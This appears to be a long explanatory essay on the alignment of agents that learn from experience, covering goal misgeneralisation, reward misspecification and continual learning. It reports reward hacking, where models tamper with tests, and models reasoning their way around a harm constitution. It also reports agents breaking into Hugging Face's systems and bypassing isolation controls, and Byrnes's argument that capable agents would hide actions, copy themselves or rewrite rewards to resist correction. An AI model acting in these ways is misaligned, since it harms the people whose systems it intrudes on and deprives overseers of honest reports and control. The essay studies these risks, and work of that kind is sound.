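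The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee to worlds with infinitely many states and no restarts, where actions have lasting effects. The agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. This is an encouraging answer to "Heaven or Hell", but the assumption about similar situations excludes the case where uncertainty estimates fail. If the pipes have been swapped but the shower looks the same, the agent has no reason to ask.

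### Other people's accidents

In simulation, an agent can undo mistakes that would be final in reality. A simulated robot can spill hot oil a million times, so running three million trials becomes feasible. However, those trials measure the risk in the simulator, and, as with generated driving scenes, there may be no way to check whether it matches the real risk. Designers can also make real practice survivable, for instance by using low speeds and cold oil. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she knows enough to judge which unknown things to leave alone.

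An agent can learn from human accounts of accidents what it cannot learn from practice or simulation. These accounts draw on the experience of far more people than any agent could observe, and they often explain how the accident happened. For example, an agent looking after a house needs to know before a boiler fails that carbon monoxide has no smell. A language model can learn this from text without anyone else being poisoned.

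Such accounts seldom record how often the same action went well, so they are better evidence that something can go wrong than of how likely it is. The agent also has to recognise when an account applies to its own situation, and it may fail to, as the language models failed to recognise gravity in a column of unlabelled numbers. And because people have written about accidents that happen to people, a robot that is stronger than a person, or can't feel heat, may face or cause dangers that nobody has described.

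An agent can learn about these dangers from others' accidents, but somebody has to have the first one. If a company runs 1,000 robots and one of them burns down a kitchen, the accident is final for that robot, but the other 999 can learn from it if the company shares the data and works out the cause. Sharing lessons doesn't help with a failure that hits all the robots at once, such as one caused by a faulty software update.

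## Does an agent that foresees consequences choose the right ones?

An agent that plans must predict the result of each action and estimate how good that result would be. It can predict very accurately and still value the wrong things. Suppose a hotel puts an agent in charge of its boiler and rewards it for low fuel bills. After a year, the agent may be able to predict the temperature of every shower to the nearest degree. It will still let the water run cold when the hotel is full, because its reward depends only on fuel bills, and better predictions would only help it lower them further.

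In this case the designers chose a poor reward. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which is harder to notice because the agent's behavior looks right until the situation changes.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a game that other researchers had used to measure how well skills carry over to new levels. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, and collecting it earned the agent 10 points. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

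This is goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a different problem. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and, on average,

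$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

In a small maze, a path straight to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for the path of a policy that had memorised its moves and got lost from a new starting point.

Like DreamerV3, the CoinRun agent had separate actor and critic networks. The critic gave much higher values to positions near the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers also built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest value just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A reward for coins had therefore produced an actor that moved right and a critic that valued the end wall. A planner with a perfect world model and this critic would foresee missing the coin but have no reason to turn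 back.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, even though its observations included its past rewards, which showed that it was doing badly. Random movement would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at following made the result worse.

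### More of the same experience doesn't help

In every ordinary CoinRun level, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same 10 points. Each level is equally good evidence for both goals, however many levels the agent trains on. *CoinRun*, a 2023 follow-up paper, reports an agent that trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always on the right. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent got it in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 56%, since a coin often lies in the path of an agent running right. The paper suggests that the agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

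When the data fit two goals equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that are simpler to recognise or that bring reward more often. In one of their mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The designers could have meant "go to yellow things" or "go to lines", and the agent's experience was consistent with both, so its choice isn't clearly a mistake.

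An agent can learn which goal is right from experience in which the two goals require different actions. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it, and larger shares helped further. The 2% result is encouraging because the other 98% of levels still gave no information about which goal was right. However, the variation has to be large enough. In a maze where the goal was always somewhere in the upper right corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the researchers made that region quite large.

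Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a small share of informative levels can also fail. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the goals come apart in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal then loses at most $\alpha$ on average. If training may stop anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, and

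$$\alpha \le \varepsilon,$$

it may stop at that agent. For example, if the coin is out of place in 1% of levels and training gets within 2% of the best score, the result could be an agent that always runs right. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that it is likely, so it doesn't conflict with the good results at 2%.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The curriculum for DeepMind's AdA did this too, for a different purpose. If a mouse always runs to the corner of a maze, it has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that selects levels with high regret will therefore keep moving the cheese until the mouse learns to go to it. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable falls at most $\varepsilon$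 short of the best possible score on any mixture of the levels the program can build. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary training on random levels led to the wrong goal. The regret-based methods were more robust, though they sometimes failed too.

The guarantee assumes that the program can build a level that separates the goals, and that the reward is right in that level. Both conditions are much harder to meet outside a game. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life when she always met friends in restaurants. During a pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant talks her into going out by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Silver and Sutton also use a pandemic as their example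 of a change that an agent learning from experience could adjust to. Shah and colleagues' assistant does adjust in a sense, but by finding new arguments for its old goal.

Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could consider several goals that fit its training and defer to people when those goals conflict. This resembles asking a mentor for help when unsure what is dangerous, except that the agent would also be unsure what people want. It might have to ask constantly, because many goals fit any finite record.

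### When the reward is wrong

Reward misspecification means that the reward favours behaviour the designers don't want. In a well-known example, an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game for points went round in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. This differs from goal misgeneralisation because the boat-racing agent earned a high reward, while the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin earned nothing. More experience would only have made the boat-racing agent better at going in circles, whereas it would have corrected the CoinRun agent if it included moved coins.

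A side effect is harm that the reward leaves out, like the cold showers at the hotel. The designers could fix that case by deducting points for each complaint. The agent might then keep the tank just warm enough for a pleasant shower, which saves fuel and produces no complaints. But *Legionella* bacteria, which cause a dangerous kind of pneumonia, grow well in lukewarm water. The agent could learn about the bacteria and correctly predict an outbreak but have no reason to prevent it. The designers would have to think of every such effect to rule them out one at a time.

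### When training rewards cheating

Researchers usually call this sort of behaviour reward hacking when a language model does it. A model told to write a program that passes certain tests may tamper with the tests instead. If tampering earns the reward, training makes it more likely, which raises the question of how far the behaviour will extend to other tasks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested whether teaching a model good rules first would prevent this. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a written constitution with rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating could earn the reward. Finally, they evaluated it on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating.

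On one set of these tasks, the model without the constitution cheated 3% of the time before reinforcement learning and 38% afterwards. The models with the constitution learned to cheat too. Giving them extra reward for following the constitution during the same training did not reduce the cheating, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheats.

The habit of cheating did not spread to every kind of task. One test outside programming used tasks with an obvious flaw in the grading, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used words like "grateful". The models with the constitution still cheated less on these tasks than the original model did.

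A second experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only when they were worded as maths problems. Within 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82%. The models with the constitution had reached 60% by then and caught up after 120 steps. The original model's rate barely rose for the same requests in plain words, so it had learned a fairly narrow exception to refusing.

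Before 92% of their harmful answers, the models with the constitution reasoned that its rules didn't apply, for example because a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34% of its harmful answers. The models with the constitution hadn't simply forgotten the rules, and reminding them of the constitution didn't restore their earlier refusals. This evidence comes from one fairly small model and from training that deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, but it suggests that an agent can know a rule, recognise a case that falls under it and still reason its way around the rule.

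OpenAI researchers found that learning to reward hack in coding affected some other behaviour in larger models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to reward hack did substantially worse on three other evaluations, except that o3-mini was no more likely to invent facts. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on the paper's main measure. The effect of reward hacking on other behaviour therefore seems to depend a good deal on the model and the test.

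### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no one had directed them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents noted that this was arguably unauthorised and continued. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated effort that lasted several days.

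The incident is strong evidence that an agent can recognise a limit nobody spelled out for its exact situation and still cross it. OpenAI thinks earlier training may have contributed by reinforcing other kinds of cheating. It also found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. Knowing when to give up is an important part of judgement in unforeseen circumstances. Rewarding only success can't teach this, because an agent that gives up gets no reward.

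The agents also predicted consequences poorly. Many carried on because they misjudged how the evaluation would score them, and the break-in did not improve their results.

The incident is weaker evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. These agents ran with reduced safeguards, and their tasks required them to exploit software, which is unusually close to the behaviour that went wrong. A single incident also can't show how often agents reach a similar limit and stop.

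### Rewards that people can adjust

Silver and Sutton propose dealing with bad rewards by continually changing them. A neural network would compute the reward from what the agent observes of the user and the environment. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might at first be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If she then reports that she is exhausted, her feedback changes how the network combines these signals. The agent pursues the current reward while a second, slower process adjusts it to improve her satisfaction, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

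Silver and Sutton add that an agent could notice when its behaviour causes concern or distress and change course. They discuss the thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources, and argue that people would become worried long before then and the reward could change in response. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and concede that this process doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

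This seems a sensible way to deal with harm that people notice early and can reverse. The hotel's guests would complain about cold showers the same morning, and the boiler agent's reward could change by the next day. But the bacteria might go unnoticed until several guests were in hospital. The agent also needs a reason to respond to the concern it notices. The agent that followed the wrong partner could see its own losses but kept following, though it would probably have stopped eventually if it had gone on training.

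Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the proposal would fail completely with a powerful agent. Byrnes works on aligning reinforcement learning agents and agrees with Silver and Sutton that such agents are the likely future of AI. He first objects that a good enough planner will find unwanted ways to raise any of these signals. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for the user's approval could force the user to approve.

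Letting feedback adjust the reward doesn't help, in his view. He takes the proposal to mean something like a weighted sum of 100 measured signals,

$$R = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100},$$

where feedback sets the weights. If every choice of weights leads to dangerous behaviour once an agent maximises the sum hard enough, it makes no difference how cleverly the system picks among them.

His second objection is that correction will stop working. At present, developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. An agent that plans well enough would plan around their interference, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. Byrnes adds that a planning agent judges a plan by its learned values before any reward arrives, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug they know would feel good. If the agent's plan is to copy itself elsewhere or rewrite its own reward,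 correcting it afterwards is too late.

The first objection depends on how much the agent can do. A fitness assistant that can only send messages has few ways to raise a step count other than getting the user to walk, and feedback could correct most of its mistakes. Byrnes's case gets stronger as agents gain skill and access. The break-in at Hugging Face makes his second objection less speculative, because those agents bypassed controls meant to isolate them, although they did it to pass a test, not to protect their goals from correction.

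Sutton asked in a talk whether the threat is a property of AIs or something people project onto systems that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that in their own essay, Silver and Sutton reason about the algorithms of future agents and confidently predict what those agents will do, and that the same kind of reasoning applies to the agents' goals. Silver is more cautious than Sutton. In a podcast Byrnes quotes, he says he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research.

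A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before agents can become extremely capable. Byrnes replied that companies would probably soon correct the dishonesty of models like o3, because they can penalise lying and cheating as easily as wrong answers. Both views now look weaker, because OpenAI reports that its models were still reward hacking in 2026, in more complex ways as they became more capable. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts worse trouble from future agents, because their designers will have to write rewards in code instead of ordinary language. He may be too pessimistic, since Khursheed and colleagues used a language model to reward answers that followed a written constitution, but that reward didn't reduce cheating in their coding experiment.

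Byrnes also argues that learning from experience *alone* might be especially risky. A language model picks up much of its behaviour from human text, so he thinks its apparent kindness is some evidence of how it will act. An agent that learned mainly from rewards would have no such starting point, and it might be kind only as long as kindness was rewarded. If he is right, human data supplies some of an agent's values as well as its knowledge. Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that this protection is fragile, because 60 steps of reinforcement learning were enough to make a model that usually refused harmful requests answer most of them when they were written as maths problems.

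## Does continuing to learn after deployment solve the problem?

Adjusting an agent's reward changes its behaviour only if the agent is still learning, and most AI systems stop learning before anyone uses them. Their developers train a network, fix its weights (the numbers that determine what it does) and release it. Sutton thinks this is a strange way to build a mind. In an August 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says nobody used to need the term "continual learning", because all learning is continual.

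### A world too big to learn once

The main argument for lifelong learning is the big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Sutton set out in 2024. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so the agent can store only an approximation of it. Different approximations work best at different times, so the agent should keep revising the one it has.

Continuing to learn can help even if the world's rules never change. Suppose a town has a temperature of 0°C for half the year and 20°C for the other half, and a program that can store only one number has to predict tomorrow's temperature. Its best fixed guess is 10°C, which is wrong by 10 degrees every day. If it instead updates its guess to today's temperature each day, which researchers call tracking, it is wrong on only two days a year. However, a slightly larger program that could also read a calendar would be right every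 day without learning anything more. We can't tell from the hypothesis how much a large model loses when it stops learning, and that probably varies a lot from task to task.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where building bigger agents can't solve the problem, because the agent is part of the environment. Its example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that follow simple rules. A large enough pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so it could be an agent, but the grid always contains more than the pattern.

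They prove that an agent that stops learning in this setting is always suboptimal. But they judge agents by "interactivity", which in their experiments is roughly how much lower an agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning. An agent that stops learning can hardly score well on this measure. The proof makes the hypothesis precise, but it doesn't show that a robot in a kitchen needs lifelong learning. In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks, the kind that most AI systems use, struggled to sustain their interactivity, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

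### What Oak Lab wants to build

Sutton and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab in July 2026. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that their methods learn from each moment of experience as it comes, without storing or replaying it. Sutton had already outlined a design called OaK. According to the abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, every part of the agent learns continually, and every weight has its own learned step size.

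The step size is also called the learning rate, and no single value suits every purpose. A high rate lets an agent adjust quickly after a sudden change, as in the example of the empty room. But when nothing has changed, random noise throws the agent's estimate off more than twice as far at a rate of 0.5 as at 0.1. An agent should ideally learn quickly from signals that predict something and slowly from the rest. Oak Lab's first research post presents NetworkIDBD, an algorithm for doing this. In the lab's own tests, it found the real pattern, while the standard training method mostly learned noise. The result is only a small advance towards networks with a trillion parameters.

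In the interview, Sutton also calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Synthetic data is training material that a model or simulator generates, and AI companies use it because they are running short of human text. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data ...* gives his reasons. No one can generate data for other people's minds, he says, and any simulation of the world captures only a microscopic part of it. Someone also has to decide what to generate, which brings back the human judgement that "The Bitter Lesson" warned against.

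The evidence on synthetic data is mixed. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this happens when synthetic data replaces human data, but not when it accumulates alongside human data. The Next Web points out that Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. It is stronger for an agent that has to handle new situations, because domain randomisation and generated driving scenes both depended on what the simulator covered. The objection is therefore a good reason to add real experience, but not to give up simulators, which let an agent make mistakes it couldn't survive in reality.

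### New lessons overwrite old ones

A network that keeps learning can lose what it already knew. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains that researchers noticed this early in the history of neural networks and named it catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them without accounting for the old ones.

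Learning from new data can spoil predictions that used to be correct, even in a program with only two weights. Suppose a hotel uses a program to predict how many minutes a guest will wait for hot water. The program adds one weight if the room is on the top floor and another if it is morning. Both weights are 1, so it correctly predicts 2 minutes for a top-floor room in the morning. Then, for a month, it gets data only from top-floor rooms in the evening, when the water is hot at once. The morning weight plays no part in these predictions, so training lowers the top-floor weight to 0. The evening predictions are now right, but the next morning the program predicts 1 minute for a top-floor room instead of 2.

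Values of 0 for the top floor and 2 for the morning would have been right both times, and the program would have found them if it had seen morning and evening data mixed together. Developers usually prevent this kind of forgetting by training networks on shuffled data. An agent that learns from one continuous stream can't mix in data it hasn't seen yet. If it doesn't store past data either, as Oak Lab intends, it has to prevent forgetting some other way.

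Forgetting isn't always catastrophic. Xi and colleagues found that language-model agents mostly kept their skill in one environment while they learned another.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on one pair, tested it on new pictures from that pair, and then moved on to the next. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning.

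Well-tuned networks classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. The decline appeared with many designs and settings. Some popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser and dropout, made it worse.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant-shaped robot to walk, and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the friction stayed constant, its performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. An agent's data change whenever its behaviour does, so it can lose its ability to learn even in a stable environment.

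In the failing networks, more and more units (the small calculators that make up a network) became inactive. In a common type of network, a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no correction, so ordinary training can't reactivate it. The weights in the failing robots' networks also kept growing.

Dohare and colleagues propose a remedy called continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight contributed to an error. The new version also resets a tiny share of the network's least-used units at every step, giving them random weights as at the start of training. The network loses little because it hardly used those units, and new tasks can shape the reset ones. This kept networks learning through thousands of ImageNet tasks. With a slight penalty on large weights, it also largely kept the ant robot walking as the friction changed.

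Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning requires a random element, but their own results are less clear-cut. A penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, let a network keep improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In the robot, the same penalty left the weights so small that the robot couldn't stick to a good way of walking. They didn't run such tests on large language models because it would have been too expensive, so it isn't clear how much of their ability to learn those models would lose.

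According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The 2024 experiments by Dohare and colleagues don't show this. They distinguish loss of plasticity from forgetting. In a third experiment, a network learned 100 categories five at a time, and they kept training it on the old categories so that forgetting wouldn't affect the result.

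### Where to keep a new lesson

An agent can learn something new without changing its weights. Suppose a household robot built on a language model finds out that the cellar door sticks. It can keep this fact in its context window, the text that the model reads before each action, or write it to an external memory, such as a file or database, and look it up later. Further training can also build the fact into the weights.

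| Place | Speed | Capacity | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Usable at once, after one observation | Limited, and full after long use | The fact is lost when the context is cleared, and a wrong note misleads every later step |
| External memory | Quick to write, but the agent has to look it up | Practically unlimited | The agent may not find the right entry, or may find an outdated one |
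| Weights | Slow, usually after many examples | Large, and available without a search | New training may damage old skills, and a mistake is hard to find and undo |

If the robot's log grows by 20,000 words a day and its context holds 500,000, the context is full after 25 days. Someone then has to decide what to drop, or the robot has to summarise. An external memory postpones this choice but makes the right entry harder to find. For example, the robot may store "the cellar door sticks" but not look for it when someone asks for a bottle of wine.

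An agent doesn't have to search for knowledge stored in its weights, as it does with notes. Changing the weights can also change how the agent perceives or moves, which a note can't easily do. A page of advice on icy floors may not make a robot good at walking on them. But Dohare and colleagues report that when developers continue training a network on new data, the data usually has either too large or too small an effect. Developers commonly discard the network and train a new one on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Some companies are trying to improve on this. *Memory and Continual Learning*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes the goal of a start-up called Engram, which has yet to be backed by a measured result. Engram wants to put a team's knowledge straight into a model's weights, so that the model knows the business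 like an employee of several years.

### Training a model to take useful notes

An agent with fixed weights can improve through its notes only if they record what will help it later. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write such notes. The model gets a series of different tasks in the same environment. After each task, it rewrites a short note about the environment, which it can read during the next task. In reinforcement learning, each stage gets credit for later rewards as well as its own. If four tasks in a series earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the first attempt gets a credit of 0.5 even though it failed, because it may have uncovered something that helped later.

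In one version of FrozenLake, the buttons are A, B, C and D, and each new environment assigns them to the four directions at random. If three holes surround the starting square, a player who doesn't know the assignment falls into one on the first move 75% of the time. A good note lists each button's direction.

| Success rate of an 8B Qwen3 model | First task | Fourth task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 28% |
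| After training | 45% | 76% |

The gain on the first task shows that the trained model played better even without notes. The rise from 45% to 76% shows how much it learned from one task to the next. The pattern also held on larger maps and in series of eight tasks.

The evidence that this skill carries over to other environments is weaker. After training on FrozenLake alone, the model improved at simulated computer tasks, but it did no better on later tasks in a series than on earlier ones, so it wasn't applying lessons from one task to the next. Chen and colleagues warn against reading too much into that result, and suspect that the tasks in each series had too little in common.

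They also trained a 27B model on three scientific and engineering tasks, such as working out the equation behind a set of measurements. It roughly matched Qwen3.8-Max, one of the strongest models in the same family, although they ran Qwen3.8-Max at a low reasoning setting. Before training, in an environment where it had to find low-cost routes across a grid, the 27B model did worse on later tasks than on the first, apparently because its own notes and the costs it had uncovered confused it. More experience in the context can therefore worsen the performance of a model that hasn't learned to use it.

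Such an agent learns without weight updates, so it can't forget its old skills or lose plasticity. But its ability to learn on the job comes entirely from earlier training, as with DeepMind's AdA. Chen and colleagues also kept each environment fixed while the model worked in it, and left changing environments to future work. If the buttons switched between tasks, the note would be wrong, and the agent would have to learn to distrust it.

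### The first trial after a change

Even a perfect cure for forgetting and loss of plasticity would leave a delay. Suppose an agent needs $k$ trials to relearn a task, and the rules change every $N$ trials. The share of its trials for which it is unprepared is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{k}{N}\right).$$

An agent that needs 50 trials to learn new rules is unprepared half the time if the rules change every 100 trials, and never catches up if they change every 40. If it can learn to relearn in 5 trials, as meta-reinforcement learning tries to achieve, it is unprepared for only 5% of the time when the rules change every 100 trials. Even an agent that learns everything from a single trial is still unprepared for one trial in every 100. The ant robots' performance likewise dropped at each change in friction and recovered only with practice, even with the methods that kept them able to learn.

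Memory can shorten the delay when changes repeat. If the rules alternate between two versions and the agent remembers both, it may need only a trial or two to recognise which one applies. An agent that has forgotten the first version needs all 50 trials to relearn it.

A warning can sometimes spare the agent the delay. The hotel guest would have got the shower right the first time if the plumber had left a sign. Without a warning, lifelong learning can't help at the first encounter, and if the first mistake is irreversible, the agent never gets to use what it learns. The big world hypothesis itself implies that such encounters will keep occurring.

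### Tests that go out of date

If a robot keeps learning after it is tested, the results describe an earlier version of it. A company with 1,000 robots that each learn in a different home soon has 1,000 different systems to test. After any update that might affect how a robot carries hot oil, the company would also have to start again on the three million accident-free trips needed to show that a risk is below one in a million.

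In experiments by Khursheed and colleagues, just 60 training steps undid most of the models' refusals of one kind of harmful request. That training deliberately rewarded bad behaviour, but an agent that learns from its users could encounter rewards nearly as bad, either by accident or because someone supplies them on purpose. An agent that learns by keeping notes poses a milder version of the same problem. Testing it with an empty notebook doesn't show how it will act after a year of entries, although testers can at least read the entries.

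Those who favour continual learning can reply that a fixed system goes out of date too. The system stays the same after testing, but the conditions it works in change, so its test results no longer reflect them. An agent that keeps learning can adjust to new conditions, as Silver and Sutton argue, and feedback can correct its goals only if the agent can change. Societies also accept continued learning in people, such as drivers, who take a test once and go on learning for decades.

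This reply is good where mistakes are small and people notice them quickly. The comparison with drivers is weaker, because examiners know a lot about how people change with experience but very little about how a network will. Engineers also know that when a fixed system starts to fail, its surroundings must have changed, whereas with a learning system the cause could be a change in the surroundings or in the system itself.

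Developers can reduce the risk by letting only a copy of the agent learn, testing the copy before it replaces the working version, and keeping the old version as a backup. This restores much of the value of testing but makes learning slower. If each test takes a day and the rules change once a week, the robots follow outdated rules for at least a seventh of the time.
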